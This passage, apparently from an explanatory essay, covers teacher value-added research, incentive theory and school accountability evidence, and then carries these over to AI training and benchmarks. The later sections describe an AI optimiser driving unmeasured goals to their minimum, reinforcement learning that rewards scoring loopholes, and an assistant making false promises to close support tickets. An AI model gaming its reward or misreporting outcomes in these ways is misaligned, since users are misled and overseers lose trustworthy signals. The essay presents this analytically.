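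Teachers who raised test scores had no detectable effect on later arrests. Teachers who were one standard deviation better at improving behaviour reduced pupils' later contact with the justice system by 2% to 4%, depending on the outcome, with larger effects on serious crimes and imprisonment than on traffic tickets. Test gains did predict college attendance, much as Chetty and his co-authors had found in New York. A district that cares only about college could do reasonably well using test scores alone, though Rose and colleagues calculate that adding behaviour would still improve its decisions.

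They also estimated how much both measures miss. Teachers' total effect on arrests has an estimated standard deviation of 2.8 percentage points, which is large when roughly a quarter of pupils are arrested. Test scores, behaviour and study habits together explained no more than 4% of those effects. Nobody knows what explains the rest. It might be a conversation after class, or a teacher who noticed trouble at home, and school databases record neither. These estimates need stronger assumptions than the others, and much of the variation lies between schools, where it is harder to separate a teacher's influence from the school's.

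Several other groups have now compared the two kinds of effect. Petek and Pope (2023), in *The Multidimensional Impact of Teachers on Students*, used records from Los Angeles, which in an earlier version of the study covered more than a million pupils. They too found that the two kinds of effect were only weakly correlated. When they simulated removing the lowest-scoring teachers, choosing those teachers by both measures improved most long-term outcomes by over 50% compared with choosing them by test scores alone. The simulation assumes that teachers would behave the same way once their jobs depended on the new measure, which Jackson's warning gives reason to doubt.

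*Making Teaching Last* (Gilraine and Pope, 2020) studied another large district. Backes and colleagues compare its results with their own and those of other studies in an appendix. The table below gives some of the figures. The last two columns show how many percentage points a teacher one standard deviation better on each measure adds to a pupil's chance of graduating from high school.

| Study | Pupils | Correlation between the two effects | Better on tests | Better on behaviour |
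|---|---|---|---|---|
| Jackson | Grade 9, North Carolina | 0.15 | 0.1 | 1.5 |
| Gilraine and Pope | Grades 3–5, one large district | 0.21 | 0.12 | 0.83 |
| Rose and colleagues | Grades 4–8, North Carolina | 0.06 | 0.11 | 0.20 |
| Backes and colleagues | Grades 7, 8 and 10, Massachusetts | 0.10 | 0.0 | 0.5 |

The table uses the 2018 version of Jackson's study, for which Backes and colleagues give a correlation of 0.15. The correlation in his 2016 paper was 0.22. The correlation is low in every study, but the size of the behaviour effect varies widely, and Jackson's is the largest of the four. In the study by Rose and colleagues, the behaviour effect is less than twice the test effect, perhaps because their pupils were younger and their index excluded grades. I would not expect Jackson's ratio of twelve to one to hold everywhere. The appendix also lists a New York City study with a negative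 behaviour effect on graduation, although according to the appendix its measures aren't directly comparable.

In Massachusetts, a teacher one standard deviation better at improving behaviour raised the share of pupils who enrolled in any college by 1.1 percentage points, but had no detectable effect on enrolment at selective colleges. A teacher one standard deviation better at raising test scores increased enrolment at selective colleges by 0.4 points, but had no clear effect on whether pupils went to college. A district that scores teachers only on tests would therefore give most credit for helping pupils near the top, and a teacher who is good at keeping struggling pupils in education would look ordinary.

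Easy grading doesn't seem to explain the Massachusetts results either, because an index without grades predicted graduation about as well as the full one. But when Backes and colleagues applied the staffing test to these long-run outcomes, the estimates for behaviour became too imprecise to confirm or rule out an effect. In its latest evaluation rubric, the state widened its definition of a teacher's "impact on student learning" to include pupils' engagement and sense of belonging, according to Kappan's *measuring the quality of the teacher workforce*.

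Tests can miss academic skills too. *Teacher Effects on Complex Cognitive Skills and Social-Emotional Competencies* (Kraft, 2019) used data from a project that randomly assigned class rosters to teachers, which removes most of the worry about sorting. Teachers had large effects on pupils' grit, effort in class, and performance on complex, open-ended mathematics and reading tasks. These effects were only weakly related to the same teachers' value added on the state's standardised tests. Messick would have called this omission construct underrepresentation, since open-ended problems are surely part of mathematics.

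### Calculus at the Air Force Academy

Even in the subject a test covers, a student's gains may be gone by the following year. Carrell and West studied this at the United States Air Force Academy, an unusually good setting for the question. Students there can't choose their professors in required courses. The registrar spreads women and recruited athletes evenly across the classes and otherwise assigns students at random. All the professors of a course use the same syllabus and give the same exam at the same time. In calculus, each professor grades one exam question for every student, so a lenient marker can't favour his or her own class.

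The data cover 10,534 students who attended between 2000 and 2007. Carrell and West checked whether class assignment was random by comparing the real classes with thousands of simulated ones. Depending on the statistical test, 1 or 3 of 80 comparisons looked suspicious, and chance alone would produce about four.

After introductory calculus, every student, however little they had learned, had to take further courses that relied on it, including several in engineering. Professors were randomly assigned in these courses too. Carrell and West could therefore give each introductory professor two value-added scores, one based on students' marks in the professor's own course and one based on the same students' marks in the later courses. They call the second "deep learning", which is unrelated to the AI technique of that name.

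Both effects were real but small. A professor one standard deviation better than average on one measure raised marks in the introductory course by about 5% of a standard deviation, or about 0.6% of the final mark. A professor who was that much better on the other measure raised marks in later courses by about 5% of a standard deviation.

If professors who taught calculus well prepared their students well for engineering, the two effects should rise and fall together. Carrell and West split the later effect into a part that carries over from the first course and a part that the first exam never detected:

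$$\text{later effect} = \rho \times \text{first effect} + \text{undetected learning}$$

A $\rho$ of 1 would mean that all of the first effect lasted, and 0 that none did. The estimate is the covariance of the two effects, −0.0004, divided by the variance of the first, 0.0028, which gives −0.14. Taken at face value, the professors who raised calculus marks most slightly harmed their students' later work.

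But the covariance is not statistically significant. The data are compatible with no relationship between the two effects, so this figure does not prove that good exam results reduce later learning. Carrell and West's summary states the relationship more strongly than this number supports. They also report a correlation of −0.68 between professors' ranks on the two measures, which is much stronger than the correlation of about −0.15 implied by the covariance, but they give no significance test for it.

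Associate and full professors scored 0.69 standard deviations lower than lecturers when judged by their students' calculus marks, and 0.70 higher when judged by marks in later courses. The pattern was similar for professors with more experience or a doctorate. Student ratings showed the reverse. On all six evaluation questions that Carrell and West report, professors with higher ratings had significantly higher value added in their own course but lower value added in later courses. The later-course result was significant at the usual 5% level for three of the questions and only at the 10% level for the other three. This is decent evidence that the two usual measures of a professor, exam results and student ratings, can reward something other than lasting learning. However, it comes from one subject at one military academy, and the scores for individual professors are noisy estimates.

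Of all the professors who taught introductory calculus, the one who ranked last for students' later learning ranked sixth in student evaluations and seventh in value added on the calculus exam. A dean relying on these two usual measures would have seen two reasons to promote the professor, and would have been more confident because the measures agreed.

Carrell and West can only speculate about the cause. Every professor saw the exam in advance, and the less experienced ones may have taught mainly what was on it, while the more experienced ones may have taught more broadly and given students a better understanding. Or students in the less demanding classes may have picked up study habits that didn't work later. Researchers who run trials of AI tutors now similarly have to separate practice results from later learning.

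In schools, some of the gain lasts, but much of it fades. Carrell and West cite one study in which a fifth of teachers' effects on test scores survived into the next year, and another in which about half did, but none of the effect in mathematics remained after two years. Gilraine and Pope instead measured teachers' "long-run" value added, which scores them on their pupils' results a year later. Pupils of teachers who did well on this measure had substantially better outcomes later in life. In policy simulations, Gilraine and Pope found it about twice as effective as ordinary value added. It is cheap because it uses tests pupils already take, but its main drawback is that teachers' scores take an extra year to arrive.

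### The "worst" mathematics teacher in New York

All of these teachers lost credit because the score left out something they did well. Carolyn Abbott's score fell at least in part because she taught her pupils what they were ready to learn. She taught seventh- and eighth-grade mathematics at the Anderson School, a public school for gifted children in Manhattan. The sociologist Aaron Pallas told her story in eSchool News' *Meet the ‘worst’ 8th grade math teacher in NYC* (2012). In April 2011 the city's education department told her that her value-added results were better than those of 32% of seventh-grade mathematics teachers and 0% of eighth-grade mathematics teachers.

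After a year in Abbott's seventh-grade class, her pupils scored at the 98th percentile of the city on the 2009 state mathematics test. The model predicted that they would be at the 97th percentile as eighth-graders a year later, but they scored at the 89th. They had still outscored most of the city, but Abbott's score depended on the eight-point shortfall, which put her near the very bottom of about 1,300 eighth-grade mathematics teachers.

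Abbott's pupils fell mainly because the test didn't match her lessons. According to Join the Future's *Gross miscalculation* (2012), a summary of Pallas's article, the school had taught the material on the eighth-grade test years earlier, and Abbott was teaching more advanced mathematics by the time her pupils took it. Near the top of an easy test, a few careless slips are probably enough to lower a class by several percentiles. Abbott's possible gains were also limited by the test's ceiling, the point above which it can't register any further ability. Pupils whom the model expects at the 97th percentile can rise by three points at most, however well she teaches, but they can fall by 97. The ceiling alone doesn't explain the fall, since pupils who have reached the top of a test should stay there.

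Abbott, who later left the profession, could have raised her score by spending the spring on old material and practice for the state test, but her pupils would have learned less mathematics. In her case the score penalised good teaching, much as the phone company's closure rate penalised an honest answer about a refund.

More years of data would not have corrected Abbott's score. Averaging several years removes luck, but every new class of gifted eighth-graders would have taken the same unsuitable test. Two years later, the American Statistical Association warned that gifted pupils may show smaller gains if a model doesn't allow for them properly. The shrinkage step would have increased the error, because a score based on more years shrinks less, and each added year would have moved Abbott's score closer to her full, mistaken average.

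## What happens when an incomplete score is rewarded

Carolyn Abbott kept teaching advanced mathematics, although practice for the state test would have raised her score. A teacher whose pay or job depends on such a score has a good reason to prepare students for the test instead. Economists modelled this choice in 1991, and a later version of the model for AI replaces the teacher with a machine. Both models predict trouble under certain conditions, and there is a good deal of evidence from schools in Kenya and the United States on how often it occurs.

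### A teacher with two tasks

In *Multitask Principal-Agent Analyses*, Holmstrom and Milgrom (1991) discussed a dispute about paying teachers by their pupils' test scores. Supporters expected teachers to work harder, while opponents expected them to neglect pupils' curiosity, creative thinking, speaking and writing in favour of the basic skills on the test.

In the model a principal, here a school, hires an agent, here a teacher, who decides how much effort to put into each task. Suppose the teacher spends $t_1$ hours a week on basic skills, which the test measures, and $t_2$ hours on higher-order thinking, which it doesn't. The hours are worth $B(t_1, t_2)$ to the school and cost the teacher $C(t_1, t_2)$ in tiredness and lost free time, both counted in money. The test result is $x = t_1 + \varepsilon$, where $\varepsilon$ is luck, and the school pays

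$$\text{wage} = \alpha x + \beta$$

Here $\beta$ is a fixed salary and $\alpha$ is the bonus for each point on the test. The teacher adds hours to a task until the pay for one more hour no longer makes up for the effort. An extra hour earns the teacher $\alpha$ if spent on basic skills but nothing if spent on higher-order thinking.

For example, suppose the teacher's dislike of one more hour of basic skills is $t_1 + \tfrac{1}{2}t_2 - 15$, and their dislike of one more hour of higher-order thinking is $\tfrac{1}{2}t_1 + t_2 - 15$. The −15 means the teacher enjoys the first hours of either task. The halves mean that time spent on one task makes the other more tiring. Without a bonus, the teacher works until both values reach zero, at 10 hours of each. With a bonus of 3, the teacher chooses 14 hours of basic skills and 8 of higher-order thinking.

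The teacher now works 22 hours a week instead of 20, and the test results are better, but each extra hour of basic skills has taken half an hour from higher-order thinking. The bonus looks like a success to anyone who sees only the results. Nobody told the teacher to cut higher-order thinking, but teaching it became more tiring at the end of a longer week, and the school paid nothing extra for it.

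Whether the school should offer the bonus depends on what the lost half-hours were worth. Holmstrom and Milgrom's formula for the best bonus is

$$\alpha = \frac{B_1 - B_2\,\dfrac{C_{12}}{C_{22}}}{1 + r\sigma^2\left(C_{11} - \dfrac{C_{12}^2}{C_{22}}\right)}$$

$B_1$ is the value to the school of one more hour on basic skills, and $B_2$ is the value of one more hour on higher-order thinking. $C_{12}$ is how much an hour on one task raises the cost of an hour on the other, while $C_{11}$ and $C_{22}$ are how much an hour on each task raises the cost of the next hour on the same task. The ratio $C_{12}/C_{22}$ is therefore the unmeasured time lost for each measured hour gained, which is one half in the example. The top line is the value of the extra hour minus the value of the time it displaces.

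The bottom line deals with risk. A noisy test (a large $\sigma^2$) makes part of the teacher's pay depend on chance, and a teacher who dislikes risk (a large $r$) wants compensation for that, so the best bonus is smaller.

If the test has no noise, the best bonus in the example is $B_1 - \tfrac{1}{2}B_2$. When an hour of basic skills is worth 4 and an hour of higher-order thinking is worth 2, the school should pay 3. If the hour of higher-order thinking is worth 8 instead, the best bonus is zero, even though basic skills are still valuable and the test measures them perfectly. Above 8, the bonus is negative, so the teacher would be charged for good results. A teacher could avoid the charge by deliberately letting pupils do badly, so in practice the school would do best to pay no bonus.

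The two tasks may also help each other. A teacher whose pupils read fluently may find it easier to get them arguing about a book. $C_{12}$ is then negative, a bonus for basic skills also increases the time spent on higher-order thinking, and the best bonus is larger than it would be if the tasks were unrelated. Much of the dispute over test bonuses therefore depends on a factual question, whether the tasks compete for a teacher's time and energy, and the model alone doesn't prove the opponents of bonuses right.

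### When a fixed wage is best

Home builders are often late, which can badly disrupt a household. Yet home remodelling contracts seldom include a bonus for finishing on time, while commercial building contracts often do. Holmstrom and Milgrom think this is because commercial buyers can specify and check the quality of the work. A homeowner can check the completion date, but has no good measure of courtesy, helpful advice or attention to detail.

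They prove that the homeowner should pay a fixed price with no bonus if three assumptions hold: an hour spent on care tires the builder exactly as much as an hour spent on speed, a job done with no care is worth nothing, and the builder will willingly work some hours without a bonus.

Under these assumptions, even a tiny bonus for speed makes the job worthless. The builder earns extra only for hours spent on speed, and so spends all of them on speed. A penalty for speed also fails, because the builder would neglect the deadline and work fewer hours. With no bonus, the builder doesn't mind how the hours are divided and is willing to divide them as the homeowner asks. This holds even for a builder who is indifferent to risk, so noise in the measurement isn't the reason.

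A fixed wage gets work done only if builders or teachers will do some work without a bonus. Economists' earlier models usually assumed they wouldn't, which did no harm because each agent in those models had only one task. Holmstrom and Milgrom assume instead that people enjoy working up to some limit, and that teachers would teach some higher-order thinking without a financial incentive to do so. This is plausible for most teachers, but it can't be taken for granted everywhere, since many teachers in rural Kenya, on secure salaries, were often absent.

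Real tasks are rarely perfect substitutes, so a small bonus won't usually eliminate all unmeasured work. Holmström's Nobel lecture, *Pay For Performance and Beyond* (2016), describes two ways an employer can encourage such work. The employer can find some measure of it, however poor, and pay for that, or pay less for the work that is easy to measure. Paying less helps because the employee then gives up less pay by spending time on other work.

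He also describes a case in which the agent can raise the measured result by doing something worthless. The employer then gets nothing for the bonus, whereas in the two-task model it at least buys more basic skills. Managers at the American bank Wells Fargo earned bonuses for selling existing customers more products, and as the targets rose, some of them opened accounts without the customers' knowledge. The accounts earned the bank about $2.6 million, and it paid $185 million in penalties. In Atlanta's public schools, an investigation found cheating on a 2009 test in 44 of 56 schools and concluded that 178 teachers and principals had corrected pupils' answers. Eleven teachers were convicted of racketeering in 2015.

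### An optimiser that sees part of the goal

The teacher in Holmstrom and Milgrom's model has some interest in the work apart from the pay. *Consequences of Misaligned AI* (Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell, 2021) instead models a machine with no such interest. A person cares about $L$ attributes of the world and always prefers more of each. The machine's objective covers only $J < L$ of them, so it is a proxy for what the person wants. All the attributes draw on a shared, limited resource. The machine changes the world step by step until its objective is as high as possible.

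Their example is a system that recommends content on a website. The designers care about advertising revenue, the quality of users' engagement, the diversity of the content and the well-being of the community. Utility, the measure of how good the situation is for the designers, is the sum of the four:

$$U = s_A + s_B + s_C + s_D, \qquad s_A^2 + s_B^2 + s_C^2 + s_D^2 \le 100$$

The limit on the squares stands for users' finite attention and the space on the screen. Because the attributes are squared, raising one from 7 to 8 uses 15 units of the limit, while raising it from 1 to 2 uses only 3. Revenue is easy to measure and well-being is very hard to measure, so the designers tell the system to maximise revenue plus engagement quality.

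Suppose the site starts with revenue and engagement at 3 each and diversity and well-being at 6 each. Suppose also that no attribute can fall below zero, and that the system always raises the two measured attributes equally and cuts the other two equally. The starting values and the floor are additions to Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell's example. The squares initially add up to 90, so 10 units of the budget are unused.

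| Revenue, engagement | Diversity, well-being | Objective | Utility |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 each | 6 each | 6 | 18 |
| 3.74 each | 6 each | 7.5 | 19.5 |
| 5 each | 5 each | 10 | 20 |
| 6 each | 3.74 each | 12 | 19.5 |
| 7 each | 1 each | 14 | 16 |
| 7.07 each | 0 each | 14.1 | 14.1 |

The system first spends the unused budget, which harms nothing and raises utility to about 19.5. It then takes resources from diversity and well-being. At first this also raises utility, because the site had been short of revenue and engagement, and utility reaches 20, the highest value the budget allows. After that, every further gain on the objective lowers utility. In the last step, the objective rises by about 0.14 while diversity and well-being fall by a combined 2. Designers who tracked only the objective would see it improve throughout.

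Until diversity reaches its minimum, the system can still gain some revenue by cutting diversity slightly and using the resources this frees. Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell prove that if this process settles, every attribute missing from the score ends up at its minimum.

The paper's main theorem gives the conditions under which this is a disaster. Pursuing a fixed, incomplete objective eventually takes the person below any given level of utility, however low, if two conditions hold. The first is that changing the world far enough in any direction makes it either impossible or undesirable. (Mathematically, for every level of utility, the set of feasible states with at least that utility is compact.) Under some further technical assumptions, this holds, for example, when each attribute adds less and less utility for the resources it uses. The second condition is that at least one attribute missing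 from the objective can fall far enough. With a floor of zero, the loss in the example stops at 14.1, but a community's well-being could plausibly get much worse than zero if the site filled with harassment.

The compactness condition is also necessary. Where it fails, a system can push some incomplete objective to its limit while utility keeps returning to an acceptable level. The result holds for any optimisation method, so using a better algorithm doesn't help.

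The theorem describes the eventual outcome but doesn't estimate how soon it occurs. A system that stopped at the third row of the table would only have benefited its designers. The theorem also assumes that the attributes compete for a resource. If better engagement made a community healthier without making anything else worse, the early gains could be larger and last longer.

### Updating the objective

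Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell propose that people keep changing the objective as the situation changes. At each point the objective should contain the attributes with the highest "sensitivity", the extra utility from one more unit of the shared resource. In the example, an attribute at level $s$ has a sensitivity of $1/(2s)$, so the attributes at the lowest levels have the highest sensitivity. At the start, revenue and engagement have a sensitivity of 1/6, while diversity and well-being have 1/12, so the objective should contain revenue and engagement. When all four reach 5, the sensitivities are equal and the designers should stop the system. If they notice only when revenue and engagement have reached 6, they can switch the objective to diversity and well-being until the sensitivities are equal again.

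The guarantee holds only if the system cuts an unmentioned attribute solely to raise a measured one. If it might cut unmentioned attributes for no gain, the only safe policy is to switch it off at once. The system must also change the world slowly compared with the time people need to react, and must not stop them from changing the objective.

Another remedy is to hold constant every attribute the objective omits, so that any gain on the objective is a real gain. In theory, combining this with regular updates leads to the best possible state. But a designer who forgot about well-being is unlikely to have told the system to hold it constant.

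Updating has a similar weakness, because the people in the model can see every attribute, including those they can't put into the objective. Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell describe community well-being as extremely hard to measure. Updating is still useful if an occasional rough check is easier than a continuous score. Designers who interview some users every month may notice that a community is getting worse long before they could write a formula for its well-being.

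### Prizes for teachers in Kenya

In the 1990s many American states began to reward or punish schools for their test results. Economists were trying in the same period to explain why firms rarely tie pay to objective measures, according to an article on VoxEU, a website where economists summarise research. Schools have since provided some of the best evidence on whether the multitask model's warnings are justified.

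*Teacher Incentives* (Glewwe, Ilias and Kremer, 2010) reports one of the clearest experiments, which covered 100 primary schools with below-average results in western Kenya. Teachers there were paid mostly according to their education and experience, and they were absent about 20% of the time. Fifty of the schools, chosen at random, entered a prize programme in 1998 and 1999. A Dutch charity gave prizes to teachers in the schools with the highest scores or the greatest improvement on the district exams. The prizes ranged from bed linen to a suit and were worth 21% to 43% of a typical teacher's monthly salary.

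The charity had foreseen some ways to cheat the formula. It counted only pupils who were enrolled when the programme began, so that schools couldn't recruit good pupils for the exam. It also gave anyone who missed a multiple-choice exam a score of 15 out of 100, so that schools wouldn't push out weak pupils, who would probably have scored about 25 by guessing.

By the second year, the prize schools scored 0.22 standard deviations higher on the prize formula than the comparison schools, enough to move an average pupil from the 50th percentile to about the 59th. About two-thirds of this gain came from getting more pupils to sit the exam, an easy way for teachers to raise their score under a rule meant to protect weak pupils. Turnout was 7 percentage points higher, but no fewer pupils dropped out, so the extra candidates were children who were already enrolled.

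The remaining third came from better marks. In the prize schools, pupils who took the district exams scored about 0.14 standard deviations higher, though the evidence for this was only moderately strong. The charity also gave a separate exam with mostly fill-in-the-blank questions and no prizes attached, and the prize schools did no better on it. Glewwe and colleagues add that the estimates are imprecise, so the difference in results between the two exams could be due to chance.

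Teachers' behaviour suggests why the gains were narrow. Their attendance, checked by random visits, did not improve. Three-quarters of the teachers interviewed said they had set more homework because of the programme, but their pupils reported no more than pupils elsewhere. Exam preparation did increase, usually in the evenings, at weekends and during holidays. Pupils in the prize schools also did relatively better on multiple-choice questions, probably because teachers had told them never to leave one blank. A year after the prizes ended, the prize schools' advantage on the formula had disappeared.

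This supports only part of the multitask model. As the model predicts, teachers put their extra effort into what the prizes rewarded. The score rose much more than learning did, but there is no sign that teachers neglected their other work. Attendance, homework and results on the separate exam were no worse than in the comparison schools, perhaps because much of the preparation happened outside school hours.

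Glewwe and colleagues also warn against generalising from one design. The programme was temporary, and a permanent one might have given teachers more reason to invest in lasting learning. In a randomised trial in India that paid teachers for improved scores, pupils did better on unfamiliar questions designed to test understanding, and in subjects that earned no bonus. As in Kenya, attendance did not improve. The gains might reflect better teaching, or exam skills that pupils could use on other tests.

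### Which pupils gained in Chicago

From 1996, Chicago held back pupils with low test scores and put low-scoring schools on probation. The economist Brian Jacob compared the results with the city's earlier trend and with other large cities in the region. According to Dee and Jacob's *The Impact of No Child Left Behind on Students, Teachers, and Schools* (2010), he found that mathematics and reading scores rose, but younger pupils did not make similar gains on a state exam that carried no such consequences. He also found that teachers placed more children in special education. Glewwe and colleagues cite an estimate that 4% to 5% of Chicago's elementary teachers helped their pupils cheat.

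Even a real gain may benefit only some pupils. No Child Left Behind, a 2001 federal law, required states to test pupils in reading and mathematics every year from grade 3 to grade 8. It rated schools by their progress towards a target share of "proficient" pupils. Schools that received federal money for poor children faced increasingly severe penalties if they repeatedly fell short, up to having their staff replaced.

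Suppose the proficiency mark is 60 and three pupils score 25, 57 and 85. If a teacher raises the second pupil's score to 61, the school's count of proficient pupils goes up by one. Raising the first pupil's score to 45 is a gain of five times as many points, but it leaves the count unchanged. The third pupil counts as proficient whatever the teacher does.

Neal and Schanzenbach (2010), in *Left Behind by Design*, found this pattern in Chicago after both the 1996 reforms and the federal law. The rule didn't count progress that fell short of the line. Reading and mathematics scores rose noticeably for pupils in the middle of the range, but not for the least academically advantaged.

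The pattern may not have been as strong elsewhere. Dee and Jacob's national study found no evidence that the law harmed the highest- or lowest-achieving pupils, and its gains in mathematics were similar across the range. This suggests that a proficiency target won't always lead schools to abandon their weakest pupils, but it doesn't refute the Chicago result, because average effects for whole states could conceal what happened in one city.

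### Real gains, and a mixed record later

Unlike the Kenyan researchers, Dee and Jacob had no obvious comparison group, because the federal law applied to every state at once. But some states already had similar systems, so the law changed less for them. *The Impact of No Child Left Behind on Student Achievement* (Dee and Jacob, 2009) compared changes in scores in those states with changes in states where the pressure was new. It used scores from the National Assessment of Educational Progress, a federal test that didn't affect schools' ratings, so coaching for a state's own exam would have helped less.

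By 2007 the law had raised fourth-grade mathematics scores by 0.22 standard deviations, about as much as scores rose under Kenya's prize formula, but on a test where nobody was paid for higher scores. Eighth-grade mathematics scores also improved somewhat, mainly among groups with low earlier scores. Reading scores did not improve in either grade.

As critics had predicted, the law led teachers to move time from science and social studies to the tested subjects, particularly reading, which makes the lack of progress in reading more disappointing. But teachers also reported better attendance, punctuality and intellectual interest among their pupils, which critics had not foreseen. Jackson found that tests largely miss this kind of behaviour. School districts also spent nearly $600 more per pupil, so the rewards and penalties may not have caused all the gains in mathematics.

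Strong individual incentives have had encouraging results in Washington DC. From 2009 the city rated its teachers on classroom observations, pupils' results and other measures, dismissed those with persistently low ratings and offered large pay rises to the best. Thomas Dee and James Wyckoff, in *Incentives, Selection, and Teacher Performance* (2015), compared teachers just above and just below the thresholds for these consequences, who should be very similar apart from the incentive. Teachers under threat of dismissal were more likely to leave voluntarily, and those who stayed improved, as did strong teachers who were close to a permanent rise. But the improvements were in the same ratings that decided pay and dismissal, so this comparison can't show how much the teachers improved in ways the ratings missed.

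In *School Accountability, Postsecondary Attainment, and Earnings* (2016), David Deming and colleagues followed pupils from Texas high schools into college and work, and compared year groups whose schools faced different amounts of pressure from the state's ratings. When a school risked the lowest rating, its pupils did better on the state exam, were later more likely to finish a four-year degree, and earned more at 25. When a school was trying to move up to a higher rating, its pupils did not benefit overall, and those with low scores later had less education and lower earnings. These schools had put more low-scoring pupils into special education, where their results didn't count towards the rating.

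The same exam therefore helped some pupils and harmed others, depending on how their school could most easily reach the next rating. The worst schools may have had a lot of room to improve teaching, much as the recommender had unused budget at the start. A school close to a better rating could reach it more easily by changing which pupils counted. The harm to low-scoring pupils showed up in their later earnings, years after the schools had received their ratings.

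### Remedies tried in schools

Teachers can prepare pupils for particular questions only if they can guess what the questions will be. In *Pay for Percentile* (2012), Gadi Barlevy and Derek Neal therefore proposed using new questions every year. Schools usually repeat old questions and formats because this makes it easier to compare scores from one year to the next. Barlevy and Neal don't need this comparison because they rank pupils within a single year. Each pupil competes with pupils at other schools who had similar earlier results, and a teacher's bonus depends on how many of these contests their pupils win.

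Suppose Maya outscores 14 of the 20 similar pupils in her group. Her teacher gets credit for 70% of the contests, however hard this year's exam was. A weak pupil's contests count as much as a strong pupil's, so the scheme also removes the reason to concentrate on children near a pass mark. But new mathematics questions still measure only mathematics, so a teacher who drops class discussion to teach a broad range of mathematics would also do well under this scheme.

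Combining several measures addresses that problem more directly. Washington used classroom observations because they can capture things that exams don't, and Petek and Pope's simulation supported combining test and behaviour effects. Holmström's lecture explains why adding a noisy measure can also mean weakening the other rewards. If two tasks compete directly for the same hours, the employer has to reward both equally or the employee will drop the one that pays less. The reward for a noisily measured task has to be weak, since otherwise luck decides people's pay, so the reward for the well-measured task has to be weak as well. Adding a poor measure of class discussion while keeping a large bonus for mathematics would therefore do little for discussion.

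Weaker stakes reduce both neglect and cheating, and in the model they are the main remedy when something important can't be measured. But weakening the stakes also sacrifices the incentive's benefits. Kenyan teachers on fixed salaries missed a fifth of their working days, and American pupils in the early grades made real progress in mathematics after penalties were introduced. A large bonus could do more harm in a district whose teachers are competent and neglect nothing than in one where many classrooms have no teacher.

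The employer can also separate the work. Holmstrom and Milgrom find that it is best to put easily measured tasks in one job and hard-to-measure tasks in another. A school could have one teacher drill basic skills with a bonus for results and another lead discussions on a fixed salary. To reduce absence, an employer can reward attendance itself. Glewwe and colleagues cite a programme in India where this worked and people from outside the school did the monitoring.

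### Training a model and paying a teacher

If the phone company pays its vendor for each closed ticket, the vendor's engineers are in much the same position as the teacher, and they too may care somewhat about the work that earns nothing. Holmstrom and Milgrom's model applies to them almost unchanged, and it implies that the company should pay less for closed tickets or also pay for accurate refund dates.

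The assistant that the engineers train is closer to Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell's optimiser. In reinforcement learning, a common training method, a program scores the system's attempts at a task and adjusts the system so that high-scoring attempts become more likely. An attempt's honesty affects the adjustment only if it affects the score, which is one concern about training on users' approval. The competition for resources also carries over to some extent, because an assistant's reply can hold only so much and a developer has limited training examples and computing time.

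AI training has no exact equivalent of a fixed wage. A teacher without a bonus still teaches, partly because the teacher cares about the children, but a system that received the same reward for every attempt would learn nothing from it. However, developers rarely begin with a blank system. A language model has already learned many habits from human writing, including some helpful and honest ones, and these may survive if the reward doesn't work against them. Stopping the training early, or penalising large departures from the earlier model, therefore helps protect these habits, much as weak stakes help protect the unrewarded parts of teaching. But unlike a good teacher, who may resist a bad incentive, an optimiser in Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell's model preserves an unrewarded quality only when nothing can be gained by sacrificing it.

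Training can also find weaknesses in a scoring rule faster than people can. Some Kenyan teachers understood the prize formula only after the first award ceremony, and the charity disqualified just one of its 50 schools for cheating. Many teachers presumably never looked for loopholes or would have been ashamed to use them. Automated training can try a vast number of variations and will reinforce any that score well, including ones no engineer thought of.

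Competition between tasks may be weaker in AI than in a classroom. A teacher's hours are limited, but training a model to solve mathematics problems can also improve its programming. In Holmstrom and Milgrom's terms, such tasks are complements, so rewarding one helps the other. Salaudeen and colleagues observe that methods which raise scores on several benchmarks tend to help on new tasks, which suggests that abilities often improve together. There is less reason to expect honesty to improve with them, because being honest can prevent the phone company's assistant from closing a ticket.

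Developers have a considerable advantage over school districts when they update an objective. If they notice that a new version of a model makes more false promises, they can change the reward and train again from an earlier saved copy, whereas a school can't undo a year of a pupil's education. But developers will notice only if somebody checks the promises, and a rising closure rate gives nobody a reason to check them.

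## Which AI behaviours the public benchmarks cover

Public benchmarks include tens of thousands of questions that test whether an AI system makes things up, but until recently they included almost none that test whether it could copy itself onto another computer. This difference comes from benchmark makers' choices about what to measure and where to get the tasks.

### Benchmarks presented as general

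In the 1980s DARPA, the US defence research agency, sponsored a new kind of competition in speech recognition and machine translation. Competitors worked on the same task with the same data, and a referee scored them. Researchers who had been getting results about twice a year could now test an idea every hour. Raji, Bender and colleagues (2021) recount this history in *AI and the Everything in the Whole Wide World Benchmark*. They argue that later benchmark makers kept the format but gave up the narrow, practical tasks that had justified it.

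The title of Raji and colleagues' paper comes from a children's book in which Sesame Street's Grover visits a museum that is supposed to hold everything in the world. One room is for carrots and another is for things that can tickle you. Raji and colleagues found the contents of GLUE, a benchmark of "general language understanding", about as haphazard. Its makers informally asked colleagues for task ideas, received 30, and dropped those with licensing problems, awkward formats or too little room for improvement. The remaining tasks were all in English, used only single sentences or pairs of sentences, and didn't test how meaning depends on the situation. ImageNet's makers took its categories from an English word database, and 45% of its pictures came from the United States, compared with about 1% each from China and India.

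These gaps matter more because people have treated the benchmarks as tests of general ability rather than of particular tasks. In 2021, when a model beat the human score on SuperGLUE, GLUE's successor, Microsoft called the result an important milestone towards general AI. Raji and colleagues thought adding more tasks would not help, because any finite collection has the same problem. But they examined only two benchmarks closely, so they could not show how common such faults were.

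### What 445 benchmark papers reported

Four years later, Bean and colleagues published a quantitative review of benchmark papers. They started with 46,114 papers from six leading conferences on machine learning and language processing. A keyword search cut these to 2,189, and a language model cut them to 522. A team of 29 expert reviewers then kept the 445 that introduced a new or substantially changed benchmark. For each paper, a reviewer answered 21 questions about what the benchmark was supposed to measure, where its tasks came from, how it scored answers and what evidence supported its claims.

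Most papers (78.2%) defined what they were measuring, but 47.8% of those definitions were contested, as definitions of "harmlessness" usually are. About 59% of the papers therefore had either a contested definition or none. This makes omissions hard to spot, because readers can't tell which part of harmlessness a test has missed without a definition of what harmlessness includes.

Benchmark makers often built tasks from readily available data. They relied on it entirely in 12.3% of cases and partly in another 27.0%. Only 17.1% chose any of their questions at random from a defined range, and fewer than 10% used complete real-world tasks, such as writing a working database query. Only 16.0% used statistical tests or estimates of uncertainty to compare results. Without these, a reader can't tell whether a model's one-point lead is due to chance.

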